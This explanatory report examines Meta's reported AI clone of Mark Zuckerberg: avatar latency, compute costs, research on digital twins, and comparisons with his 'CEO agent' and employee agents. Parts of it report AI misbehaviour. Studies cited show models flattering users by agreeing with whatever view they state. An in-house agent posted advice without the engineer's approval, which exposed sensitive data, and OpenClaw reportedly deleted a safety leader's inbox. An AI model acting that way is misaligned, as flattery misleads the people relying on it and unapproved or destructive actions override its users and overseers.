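Researchers have built programs that generate a moving face quickly, but they measure speed in different ways. *StreamingTalker* (2025) reports how soon the first frame appears after the sound arrives, while *LeapTalk* reports how many frames its program can generate per second. The hardware also differs, from the RTX 4090, a graphics processor for gaming computers, to the H100 and H200, which are much more expensive chips for data centres.

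| System | What it makes | Measured speed | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StreamingTalker* | Movements of a 3D face | First frame after 25 milliseconds; up to 40 frames a second | One RTX 4090 |
| *EchoAvatar* | Movements of an avatar | Each 266-millisecond piece takes less than 266 milliseconds | H200 or RTX 4090 |
| *LeapTalk* | Realistic video of a head | Up to 200 frames a second | One |
| *Live Avatar* | Realistic video from a very large model | First frame after 1.21 seconds; 45 frames a second | Five H100s |

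*StreamingTalker* has the fastest first frame in the table but also the least complete, because it computes only how a face should move. Another program must still turn the movements into realistic skin and hair. *EchoAvatar*'s result matters because a live system must generate each piece at least as fast as the piece plays. If each 266-millisecond piece took 300 milliseconds to make, the avatar would be more than a second behind after ten seconds of talking.

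*Live Avatar* produces high-quality video, but it needs a lot of computing power and responds with a delay. Its model has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. To run it live, the researchers gave each of five processors one pass of the diffusion process, so that several frames move through the processors at once, as on an assembly line. The resulting video is smooth, but the first frame still has to go through all five processors. Sending data over the network brings the total delay to about three seconds, which *Live Avatar* describes as too slow for seamless two-way conversation.

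The face is the last stage, so an employee has to wait for the others first. The figures below are plausible values for a well-built system, not measurements of the clone. Each figure is only the delay that a stage adds before the first sound and picture, because every stage starts as soon as the previous one has produced some output.

| Stage | Illustrative delay |
|---|---|
| Judging that the employee has finished | 250 milliseconds |
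| Completing the transcript | 50 milliseconds |
| Searching Zuckerberg's statements | 50 milliseconds |
| Writing the first few words | 350 milliseconds |
| Producing the first sound | 150 milliseconds |
| Producing the first frames of the face | 150 milliseconds |
| Sending data to the server and back | 100 milliseconds |
| Total | 1,100 milliseconds |

In conversation, people typically leave a gap of only about 200 milliseconds between speakers, because they start planning their reply before the other person has finished. The system in the example takes more than five times as long. Its total delay would rise to 2,160 milliseconds if the face took 1.21 seconds to appear, as in *Live Avatar*, and would still be 975 milliseconds if the face took only 25. Beyond a certain point, a faster face hardly helps, and engineers have to save time on the language model and on judging when the user has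 finished speaking.

The Muse avatar's delay of about 870 milliseconds is slightly shorter than the example's but still more than four times the human gap. Meta achieves this with a picture of 448 by 768 pixels, which has about a sixth as many pixels as a full high-definition picture.

A one-second delay may bother employees less when they ask whether to postpone a launch, because they expect the boss to think for a moment, but the same pause after "good morning" is awkward. Engineers can also fill the gap by having the clone nod or say "hm" while the language model is still writing.

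The AI figure also has to respond quickly to interruptions. *AVTR-1* distinguishes the delay before a reply from "interruption latency", which is how long the figure keeps talking after the user cuts in. Shortening either delay can make the video less smooth. A system that prepares several seconds of speech and video in advance is less likely to stutter, but it must discard more when the employee interrupts. It also has to track which words the employee heard, or it may later refer to advice that it wrote but never spoke.

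### Why is it hard to serve many people?

A text chatbot needs a chip only in short bursts, so while one user reads a reply, the same chip can work on replies for many others. A live face needs new frames constantly, even while the employee is talking and the figure only nods. At 25 frames a second, a ten-minute conversation requires 15,000 frames.

Suppose each live conversation occupies one processor. If 1 per cent of Meta's roughly 78,000 employees talked to the clone at once, Meta would need about 780 processors. If Meta offered such characters to a billion users of its apps and 1 per cent of them talked at once, it would need ten million. An H100 processor can draw up to 700 watts, so ten million of them could draw up to seven gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

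One processor per conversation is only a convenient assumption. *Live Avatar* uses five, which would raise the totals to 3,900 processors for the staff and 50 million for the billion users. *LeapTalk*'s best speed of 200 frames a second would in theory let one processor handle eight conversations at 25 frames a second. That would lower the totals to 98 and 1.25 million, not counting the processors that run the language model and the voice.

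The example helps explain why the Financial Times's sources mentioned realism and lag together when describing the difficulty of scaling up. Meta can use fewer chips by making smaller pictures or running fewer diffusion passes, but the face may then look less real. It can also run more conversations on each chip, but then some frames have to wait and the replies slow down. The only way to avoid both problems is to use more chips, which at the scale of Meta's apps means millions.

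A clone for employees largely avoids this problem. Even 3,900 processors would be a minor expense for a company that has spent billions on AI, and in practice fewer than 1 per cent of the staff might be talking to it at any moment. If Meta has held the clone back, the computing power needed to serve employees is unlikely to be the main reason.

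## How closely can a model imitate one person?

An AI version of a person can match how the person talks, correctly report what they have already said, and predict what they would say on a new subject. Suppose a Meta engineer asks the clone whether to delay a launch. The reply may sound like Zuckerberg and correctly quote what he once told investors about launches. But the engineer needs a prediction of what Zuckerberg would think of this launch, which he may never have heard of. The clone could reportedly give employees feedback on their work, which nearly always requires this kind of prediction.

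Brunet (2026) points out in *Identity from the Outside* that a chatbot can be very lifelike without resembling anyone in particular. How close an imitation seems also depends on who is judging, since a spouse will notice things that a stranger can't.

### Imitating style

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave the models samples from 100 Amazon reviewers and asked for new text in the same style. All 100 reviewers wrote very consistently, which should have made them easier to imitate, but software that measures similarity of style rated most models' texts as clearly different from the real author's. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, partly by copying whole phrases and sentences from the samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models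 struggle to imitate an ordinary person's style from a few examples.

Zuckerberg is an easier target than an Amazon reviewer, because language models have already read a great deal by and about him.

Other researchers have asked people who know the target to judge. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages. The researchers put 60 questions to the volunteer and to several imitations built on a small language model, then asked people to rank the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers who had read only a basic profile ranked one of the imitations above the real answers, but seven acquaintances put the real answers first most often. Further training helped most with everyday chat, retrieval helped most with opinions, and combining them worked best.

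In *IMPersona* (2025), a model given only instructions passed as the target person in 25 per cent of tests. Further training and a memory of the person's life raised the best result to 44 per cent.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of the lead author from 434,085 messages and a short autobiography. His friends then chatted by text with two hidden partners and picked the one they thought was him. They chose the imitation over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the author over the imitation in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be due to chance, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is now old.

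The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The friends noticed too many emojis and a catchphrase that came too early. One recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The imitation received the same exchange but did not take up the reference. Evidently, a model can have someone's history on file and still not use it at the right moment.

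Most of Meta's employees have never worked with Zuckerberg and know him mainly from public appearances, so they would judge the clone more like strangers than acquaintances. They could find it entirely convincing even if the few people who report directly to him do not.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model set up to answer as a particular real person would. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made the idea popular. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life story and their views on social issues. The researchers put each person's transcript into a language model's instructions and had the model answer as that person would on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

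People don't answer surveys the same way every time, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated 81.25 per cent of their answers. The twins matched 68.85 per cent of the original answers, and dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the twins matched people's answers as often as people repeated them.

The widely quoted 85 per cent is therefore not the share of answers that the twins got right. Random guessing would have scored 0.33 on the same scale. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14.

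Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that anyone could use for such tests. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other topics. They held back 88 of the questions to test the digital twins, and later asked the people those questions again. The twins scored 71.72 per cent on the held-back questions and the people themselves scored 81.72 per cent, a ratio of 0.88. But guessing scored 59.17 per cent, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses, so the twins' score was only a little over halfway between guessing and the people's own consistency.

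Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then set a harder test by inviting the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They compared people and twins on 164 outcomes. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between twin and person by the length of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from one. They also calculated the correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did the same. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

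| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy. They helped the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

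### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A twin can score well and still be useless for predicting one person's answers. In an invented example, four managers rate a proposal to delay a launch, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). One set of twins always gives the middle answer. Another gives the right mix of answers but assigns them to the wrong managers.

| Manager | Own answer | Middle-answer twin | Mixed-up twin |
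|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| David | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Both sets of twins match the group average exactly. The middle-answer twins are off by an average of 1.5 points on a scale with a range of six points, which gives an accuracy of 0.75, almost the same as in the large study. But their answers don't show who supports the delay and who opposes it. The mixed-up twins also reproduce the spread of opinion, but they put every manager on the wrong side.

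A market researcher may need only a group's average answer, but an employee who consults a clone of Zuckerberg needs to know how he in particular would answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) came close to real survey results without interviews or records of any individual, so success with groups is little evidence that a clone can imitate one person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, on which many models had low average errors because they stayed close to what people typically answer.

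### Are newer twins better?

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8 per cent. Their best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in the 19 new studies. The models were different, but the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap. The held-back questions came from the same survey as the material used to build the twins, and it is easier to predict someone's answer about housing costs after reading their answers about income.

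Reorganising the personal data helps only slightly. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) sorted each person's survey answers into background, ways of deciding, and preferences. With two small GPT-5.4 models and 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, this raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points compared with using the raw answers. Most of the gain came from the section on preferences, such as budgets and attitudes to risk.

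The most encouraging result comes from a later version of the interview study, in which Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and compared each twin with both the real person and a generic simulation given no personal information. Twins built from interview and survey data matched their own person's answers 73 per cent of the time and the generic simulation's 64 per cent. Participants matched their own answers 80 per cent of the time. In the 2025 mega-study, twins had been closer to the generic model than to the people they represented. The newer result shows that a strong model with rich material can now capture individuality, at least in survey opinions.

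The participants also played five games in which they divided or risked money. Twins with all the personal data predicted these decisions slightly less accurately than a method that predicted the average choice for everyone. Their error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for that method. The twins too strongly favoured whichever choice earned the most. Deciding whether to delay a launch is more like these games than like an opinion survey, because it involves a trade-off. Feedback on a project is also harder to score, because it has no fixed list of possible answers.

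### Four ways a clone could go wrong

If the person's record doesn't cover a topic, the clone could invent a position, often by defaulting to the model's own views. In the Twin-2K-500 data, about 45 per cent of the people supported more deportations, while 74 per cent of their AI twins opposed them. About 45 per cent of the people, but only 4 per cent of the twins, refused an imaginary vaccine that carried a 5 per cent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 per cent risk of death. Those twins ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, and the later interview study found almost no political slant in Claude Opus 5.5.

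There is no good measurement of how often a model imitating someone invents opinions in open conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues found that their imitation seldom made up facts, but they did not count the cases. Invented opinions are harder to catch than invented facts, because an employee can look up whether Zuckerberg attended a meeting but not whether he would dislike a design he has never seen.

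A clone may also agree with whatever the employee proposes, which researchers call sycophancy. All the models tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave users more points in favour of their view than against it, and the study found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested models on philosophical questions with two possible answers. Qwen 3 32B chose the answer matching the user's stated opinion 84 per cent of the time, and Gemma 2 27B did so 59.7 per cent of the time.

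How often models give way to users varies widely, even among models from one company. In small tests reported in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026), Claude Opus 4 gave up its position in 28 per cent of debates when the user kept objecting, Claude Sonnet 4 in 79 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 88 per cent. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers when users stated a fairly confident opinion. Across ten models, though, such an opinion shifted answers about 40 percentage points more where a model's own answers were close to evenly split than where they were consistent.

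That last finding is a problem for a clone, because the model is likely to lack a settled answer to new questions on which Zuckerberg has made no clear statement. It may agree, in Zuckerberg's voice, both with an engineer who writes "I think we should delay" and with another who wants to launch. The tests used models that weren't imitating anyone, and instructions to be blunt might help. But a friend in the message experiment noticed that the imitation let an insult pass when the real author "would've pushed back".

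A model can also drift out of character in a long conversation, because its instructions carry less weight as more text follows them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 models over a long coding session and scored, from 0 to 3, how much each still sounded like its usual assistant self. The average loss ranged from slightly below zero to 0.83 points, so some models showed no overall drift.

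Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined three open models and found that drift was most common in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. Both studies tracked the models' normal assistant character, so their figures do not apply directly to a model imitating a real person. But they suggest the clone is less likely to drift when answering a short question about code than during a long talk about somebody's career worries. Engineers can limit drift by repeating the instructions or ending conversations after a certain length.

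Finally, the clone's views may be out of date. Guo and colleagues found that adding older messages made their imitation more like the volunteer up to about eight years back, but beyond that the scores levelled off and dipped slightly. They measured likeness by overlap in wording, and opinions about strategy become outdated much faster than wording does. Meta's name refers to the metaverse, a vision of shared virtual worlds that Zuckerberg promoted heavily in 2021. A clone that gave his speeches from that year the same weight as his remarks from 2026 would badly misrepresent what he wants teams to work on.

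### How much material is there on Zuckerberg?

Zuckerberg's public statements are enough for a model to imitate how he talks and to quote him. They are a weaker guide to his judgement, because he prepared most of them for investors, users or politicians. A chief executive on an earnings call explains why the chosen plan is good, but rarely mentions which projects he nearly cancelled or what he told a team whose demonstration disappointed him.

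In the 2024 interview study, participants' short self-descriptions predicted their survey answers no better than basic demographic facts did, while long interviews with follow-up questions predicted them much better. Zuckerberg's public record is far longer than these descriptions, but it too consists largely of what he chose to present. The finding that preferences help most also suggests that Meta should collect records of his real choices, including the options he turned down and his reasons.

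Zuckerberg's "recent thinking on company strategies" would be closer to what the clone needs, but there is much less of it, and some may exist only in unrecorded conversations. Even retrieval can't supply a new view until he has put it into words.

### What could Zuckerberg check himself?

Zuckerberg's reported part in testing the clone is valuable because he can judge the imitation better than anyone else. He could catch a phrase he would never use, a false claim about his past or a strategy he has abandoned. He could also give the clone a problem he has already thought through and see whether it gives both his conclusion and his reasons.

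But Zuckerberg would be a poor judge of whether the clone's answers match his own. If he asks "Shouldn't we delay this?", a sycophantic clone will say yes, and its flattery will look like accuracy, even though it would also agree with an employee who holds the opposite view. After reading a sensible, well-phrased answer in his own style, he may also feel that he would have said the same, even if he would have answered differently a minute earlier.

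Zuckerberg also can't check the clone's answers to the full range of questions that tens of thousands of employees would ask. He doesn't know the details of most projects, and he is unlikely to sit through many hour-long conversations to see whether the clone stays in character. He could read transcripts of other people's chats, but the hindsight problem would remain.

### A test with sealed answers

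In a fair test, employees from different teams would write, say, 200 questions about real decisions that Zuckerberg has not yet discussed. Each question would give two options and the background he needs to choose between them. Zuckerberg would answer first, alone, with a sentence or two of reasons for each choice, and someone outside the project would seal his answers. At two minutes a question, this would take him just under seven hours. The clone would then answer the same questions without access to anything he said after the questions were written.

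Two weeks later, Zuckerberg would answer the same questions again without looking at his first answers, to show how consistent he is. The testers would also need to compare the clone with the same language model given only his public statements, and with a senior colleague who knows him well. The results might look like this invented example.

| Who answers | Matches with the sealed answers, out of 200 |
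|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, two weeks later | 170 |
| A senior colleague | 150 |
| The clone | 140 |
| The same model with public statements only | 132 |

Here the clone's normalized accuracy would be 140 ÷ 170, or 0.82. That is less impressive than it looks, because coin-flipping would get about 100 matches. The private material would have added only eight matches, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 questions, so Meta would need more questions before concluding that the material helped. An employee would also do better to ask the colleague.

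The clone could make the same choice as Zuckerberg for a reason he would reject, so a test should also compare their reasons. Judges who know the business could do this without being told which reasons were his, after an assistant had rewritten both sets in neutral language to hide differences in style. An experiment at the software company Zapier instead asked employees to guess whether the boss or a bot wrote an answer, but a clone can pass that kind of test with a plausible answer that the real person would never give.

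The same questions could measure the other failures. Testers would ask the clone each question in three separate conversations, once neutrally, once as an employee who favours the first option, and once as an employee who favours the second. If the clone's answer shifts towards the employee's preference, it is flattering them. Testers would repeat some questions after an hour of conversation to check for drift. They would also let the clone reply that it does not know Zuckerberg's view, and count how often it was wrong when it did answer. For a chief executive's clone, that error rate is more important than the overall score, because an employee who is told "I don't know" can ask a human manager.

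Meta would have to repeat the test with new questions every few months, because a good score in April would not show that the clone had kept up with a change of strategy in September.

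## How does the clone differ from Zuckerberg's "CEO agent"?

On 22 March 2026, three weeks before the Financial Times article, Meghan Bobrowsky reported in The Wall Street Journal that Zuckerberg was building a separate AI system, a "CEO agent" to help him do his job. The agent brings him information about the company, whereas the clone would give employees a version of his views.

### What The Wall Street Journal reported

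According to extracts in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent To Help Him Be CEO*, Bobrowsky cited one person familiar with the project. This person said the agent was still in development but was already getting Zuckerberg answers that he would normally have to go through layers of people to get. If he asks why a product is late, for example, the question may pass from an executive to a director to a manager before it reaches an engineer. The answer then comes back the same way, and each person may shorten or soften it.

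Bobrowsky's source described an agent that finds information. The account doesn't establish whether the agent can approve a budget, give an instruction or decide anything, or which of Meta's files it can search. Two days later, Claire Zillman wrote in a Fortune newsletter, *The message Mark Zuckerberg is sending with his AI sidekick* (2026), that details were "scarce".

Several outlets described the agent as more powerful than that. The Independent's *Mark Zuckerberg builds AI CEO to help him run Meta* (2026) said it could perform some of Zuckerberg's duties "autonomously". TweakTown's *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI agent to help run Meta* called it a "co-CEO" in the headline. The headline of ProPakistani's *Mark Zuckerberg is Creating an AI CEO to Replace Him* (2026) made the strongest claim, but the article described only a tool for finding information. The Next Web's *Meta’s CEO is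 developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026) was more careful, despite its title, and explained that the agent speeds up Zuckerberg's access to information and doesn't make decisions independently.

In April, Tom's Hardware called the clone "something of a pivot" from the CEO agent, while noting that the projects were separate. But Murphy did not report that Meta had moved from one to the other, and the company may well be working on both.

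Nobody has published a fuller description of the agent since March. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Zuckerberg told employees in July that the development of AI agents "has not accelerated in the way we expected" over the previous four months. He was talking about agents in general, so the remark doesn't show whether his own had stalled. The latest mention is in a Fortune commentary of 15 September, *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, by two Northwestern University professors, Ottino and Uzzi (2026). It says Zuckerberg had been using the agent, but its description closely follows Bobrowsky's and adds no new abilities. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that the agent does more than retrieve information.

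### The agents that employees were using

Bobrowsky, citing several people, also described AI tools that had spread among Meta's staff. One of them, Second Brain, indexes a project's documents and answers questions about them. An employee built it on top of Claude, a language model made by Meta's competitor Anthropic, and introduced it to colleagues as "meant to be like an AI chief of staff", a description that would also fit the CEO agent.

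Another tool, My Claw, can read an employee's chat logs and work files and contact colleagues or their agents on the employee's behalf. For example, a designer's agent could ask an engineer's agent for a date, and the engineer's agent would look it up without interrupting either person. Some of Bobrowsky's sources said Meta's internal message board had a group where employees' agents talked to each other.

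The name My Claw suggests a link with OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that became popular in early 2026. Once a user installs OpenClaw on a computer and connects it to a language model, it can use the person's files, email and other applications. If the user asks for a meeting, OpenClaw can check the calendar and send the invitation itself.

Meta encouraged employees to use OpenClaw tools and design their own agents to automate routine tasks and work more efficiently, according to the Financial Times article in The Irish Times. Zuckerberg had told investors on a January call that a single talented person could now complete projects that used to need big teams. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said on the same call that output per engineer had risen 30 per cent since the start of 2025, mostly because of AI coding agents. Ottino and Uzzi wrote that Meta later dropped its most aggressive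 plans to replace staff with agents after internal data raised doubts about whether more output from engineers meant better products.

Zuckerberg was also briefly obsessed with OpenClaw, according to its creator, Peter Steinberger, and Meta tried to buy it, Gizmodo reported. The program was risky and had deleted the entire inbox of one of Meta's safety leaders.

It is unclear how many employees still use Second Brain or My Claw. In June Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described the company's internal AI tools as fragmented and announced a programme to unify them, according to the newsletter site The State of AI. Meta has limited its employees' use of Claude, the model behind Second Brain, according to Mann's *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*.

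### AI use in performance reviews

Employees had another reason to try these tools because their managers were assessing how they used AI. In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that reviews would cover their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). At a company meeting in January, leaders linked ratings and bonuses to evidence of work done with AI, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta links employee AI usage to performance reviews & rewards* (2026).

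"Impact" was supposed to mean results, which are much harder to count than usage. According to 龙's *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, which cites The Information, Meta's performance system also tracked how many tokens engineers used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Some employees ran up their totals with pointless requests, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". One employee made an unofficial leaderboard of the 250 heaviest users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reported that Zuckerberg was not on it.

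The leaderboard's creator took it down in April, after details leaked, and Bosworth warned staff that month not to use AI tools for the sake of it. On 1 September two executives told engineers in a memo that Meta would not judge them by token counts or dashboards of AI use. They added that agents now helped with 93 per cent of code changes, so there was little left to gain from rewarding adoption.

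Meta disputes that it ever graded employees on AI usage. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had always evaluated them on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" to do so. About two dozen former employees argue otherwise in a lawsuit over the layoffs in May. Some had been on health or family leave and say they were at a disadvantage because they could not build up AI usage while away. Meta denies their allegations, and the case is continuing.

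Some of the enthusiasm Bobrowsky found on the message board in March therefore had a career motive. An employee who posted about a new agent may have found it useful or wanted a manager to see the post.

### One late product, two systems

In an invented example, a team at Meta is building a new photo search for Instagram. It was due in June and is still unfinished in August, mainly because voice search doesn't work well. An engineer on the team asks the clone whether to launch without it. That week, Zuckerberg asks the CEO agent why the product is late.

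| | The clone | The CEO agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The engineer | Zuckerberg |
| What data it needs | Zuckerberg's statements and current priorities, plus the engineer's description of the plan | Schedules, project documents, bug reports and chat logs |
| What comes out | An opinion in Zuckerberg's manner, and perhaps his face and voice | A factual explanation, ideally with links to the evidence |
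| Who can check it | Zuckerberg | The people working on the product |
| What an error costs | Weeks of work on the wrong plan | A bad decision about the team, its staff or its budget |

The clone has to predict Zuckerberg's opinion. It might find that he told another team in May to launch early and improve the product later, and that he told investors in July that voice was central to Meta's future. These statements support opposite advice, and he may never have thought about voice search for photos. If the clone advises the engineer to wait and Zuckerberg would have launched, ten people might spend three weeks on a feature he considers optional, and he might never hear about the conversation that led to it.

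The CEO agent has to find out what has already happened. Meta has not described how it does this, but such agents usually search in several steps. For example, it might find in the project schedule that testing began six weeks late. It would then search the team's messages from that period, find that the testers were waiting for computing power, and check who had been using the processors. The language model would then write Zuckerberg a short explanation.

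The CEO agent's task is easier for a language model than the clone's, because the answers exist somewhere in the company. It is also easier to test. Meta could ask the agent about ten delays that managers have already investigated and compare its explanations with theirs. Checking the clone's advice in a similar way would require asking Zuckerberg for his own opinion.

But the CEO agent could still make a serious mistake. Suppose another division took the processors after its executives agreed to this in an unrecorded meeting. The agent finds only a message in which the testers apologise for starting late, and it reports that they were at fault. Zuckerberg might then replace the testers' manager, but the team would still lack the processors. He could avoid the mistake by phoning someone on the team, but the agent is meant to save him such calls.

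The clone's errors could also reach more people. It might give the same wrong advice to hundreds of engineers, who would each assume it was what Zuckerberg wants. A wrong answer from the CEO agent reaches only Zuckerberg, though he has more power than anyone else at Meta.

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) recounted that another employee followed the bad advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the exposure lasted about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and said that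 no user data had been mishandled.

A clone that only talks could not post on a forum itself, but an employee could follow its advice just as readily, and probably more readily if it looked and sounded like the chief executive.

Ottino and Uzzi worry about a different problem with the CEO agent, which would arise even if all its answers were accurate. They distinguish "coordination friction", such as scheduling and approvals, from "cognitive friction", which comes from people who disagree. An agent that bypasses several layers of staff removes both. In the photo-search example, a manager passing on Zuckerberg's question might have added that Meta tried voice search three years earlier and users ignored it. The agent would probably not mention this, because he asked only about the delay. They also fear that an agent that learns from its user's questions will start to repeat his assumptions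 back to him more persuasively.

The worry is reasonable, but they offer no evidence that Zuckerberg's agent behaves this way. Managers can add dissent, but they also have reasons to hide bad news, particularly about a late product. An agent that reads the original bug reports could show him problems that a manager would have left out. The effect depends on whether he uses the agent to prepare for conversations with his staff or to avoid them. Ottino and Uzzi recommend that leaders treat AI as a sparring partner, and Zuckerberg could do that by asking the agent for the best evidence against his view.

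### What if Meta joined the two?

The Financial Times described the clone and the CEO agent as separate projects, and nobody has reported a plan to connect them. Any account of a combined system is therefore inference, though combining them is an obvious idea because each holds information the other lacks.

A clone that could draw on the CEO agent's information would give better advice. The photo search was late because of a shortage of processors, and more were due in two weeks. The clone could use this information to advise the engineer to wait for them, even if the engineer didn't mention the shortage. Without it, the clone might have recommended dropping voice search unnecessarily.

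The agent could also help with the shortage of material on how Zuckerberg thinks, because his questions to it would be a daily record of what concerns him. If he asked about voice features nine times in a week, the clone could reflect that interest well before he mentioned it in a speech or memo.

The main danger is that the clone would reveal things the engineer should not know. Suppose the CEO agent has found a plan to cancel the photo search in October. The clone could disclose it outright. Its engineers could forbid this, but the clone might still reveal the plan by sounding enthusiastic about every other product and evasive about photo search. Employees would quickly learn to read such differences, as they already do with human bosses.

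The usual protection is to check permissions before the search, so the clone can retrieve only documents the person asking is allowed to open. The engineer would then get advice based on the team's own schedule and bug reports, and the cancellation plan would never reach the language model. This works less well for Zuckerberg's questions to his agent. No employee has permission to read those, and if Meta trained the clone on them, it could not reliably share what it learned with one employee and withhold it from another.

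Information could also flow the other way. If the CEO agent could search employees' conversations with the clone, Zuckerberg could ask it which teams had doubts about their products. He might learn a lot in the first week. After that, employees would realise that he could read what they told the clone, and many would stop being frank with it.

A system that combined the two could also mistake the clone's opinions for Zuckerberg's. The engineer might write in the project plan, "Mark advised us to wait for voice search", meaning the clone. If Zuckerberg asked the CEO agent a month later why the product was late, the agent could find the plan and tell him that the team was following his advice. To prevent this, Meta would have to label everything the clone says as the clone's, including when employees copy it into their own documents.

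## How does the clone relate to the personal agents Meta is building?

On 29 April 2026, sixteen days after the Financial Times reported on the clone, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was building two kinds of AI agent for the public, a personal agent for individuals and a business agent for companies. The personal agent became the Muse agent, which Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. There is little evidence that the Muse agent grew out of the clone, although the two may share some technology.

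### What Zuckerberg told investors in April

In the transcript of Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said he wanted agents that understand people's goals and "work day and night" to help achieve them. The business agent would help companies find new customers and serve existing ones. He expected the personal and business agents to work together, and Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, hoped their interactions would grow into a "thriving commerce ecosystem". For example, a customer's agent might ask a furniture shop's agent whether a table is in stock and then order it.

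An analyst asked about OpenClaw, the free agent program that some of Meta's own employees were using. Zuckerberg said such programs gave an exciting glimpse of what should be possible but were still "pretty rough". People had to install OpenClaw on a computer and type commands into a terminal, which he thought a few million people could manage at most. He also said there weren't many agents he would want to give to his mother. Meta wanted an agent that billions could use without any set-up.

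Zuckerberg calls the larger goal "personal superintelligence". He uses the phrase mainly to say whom the AI should serve, though superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best humans at almost everything. On the April call he said that much of the industry talked about a centralised system that would do all of society's productive work, while Meta would give each person an AI for their own aims, such as curing diseases or finding the right shirt for a daughter. The abilities he said it would need included shopping, health, local knowledge and understanding what someone wearing Meta's glasses is looking at.

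An AI could do most of this well without being smarter than every human, and Zuckerberg gave no test for when Meta will have achieved personal superintelligence. Investors can learn more from the phrase about the kind of product Meta wants to sell than about how intelligent it will be.

Nobody on the call, including the nine analysts who asked questions, mentioned the clone, AI characters, avatars or the CEO agent. This is weak evidence about the clone, because a tool for employees brings in no revenue and investors had little reason to ask about it. It is somewhat better evidence that Meta was not about to sell lifelike characters of creators. Li suggested that agents might make money through commissions and a paid premium version, and such characters would have been an obvious addition. On the next call, on 29 July, Zuckerberg and Li did not mention them in their prepared remarks either.

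### From Muse Spark to the Muse agent

MSL took about ten months to produce Muse Spark. Wang joined Meta in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, the data company he co-founded, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg told investors in April that Meta's product teams had been building prototypes on its older models or on other companies' models, but could now build on Muse Spark.

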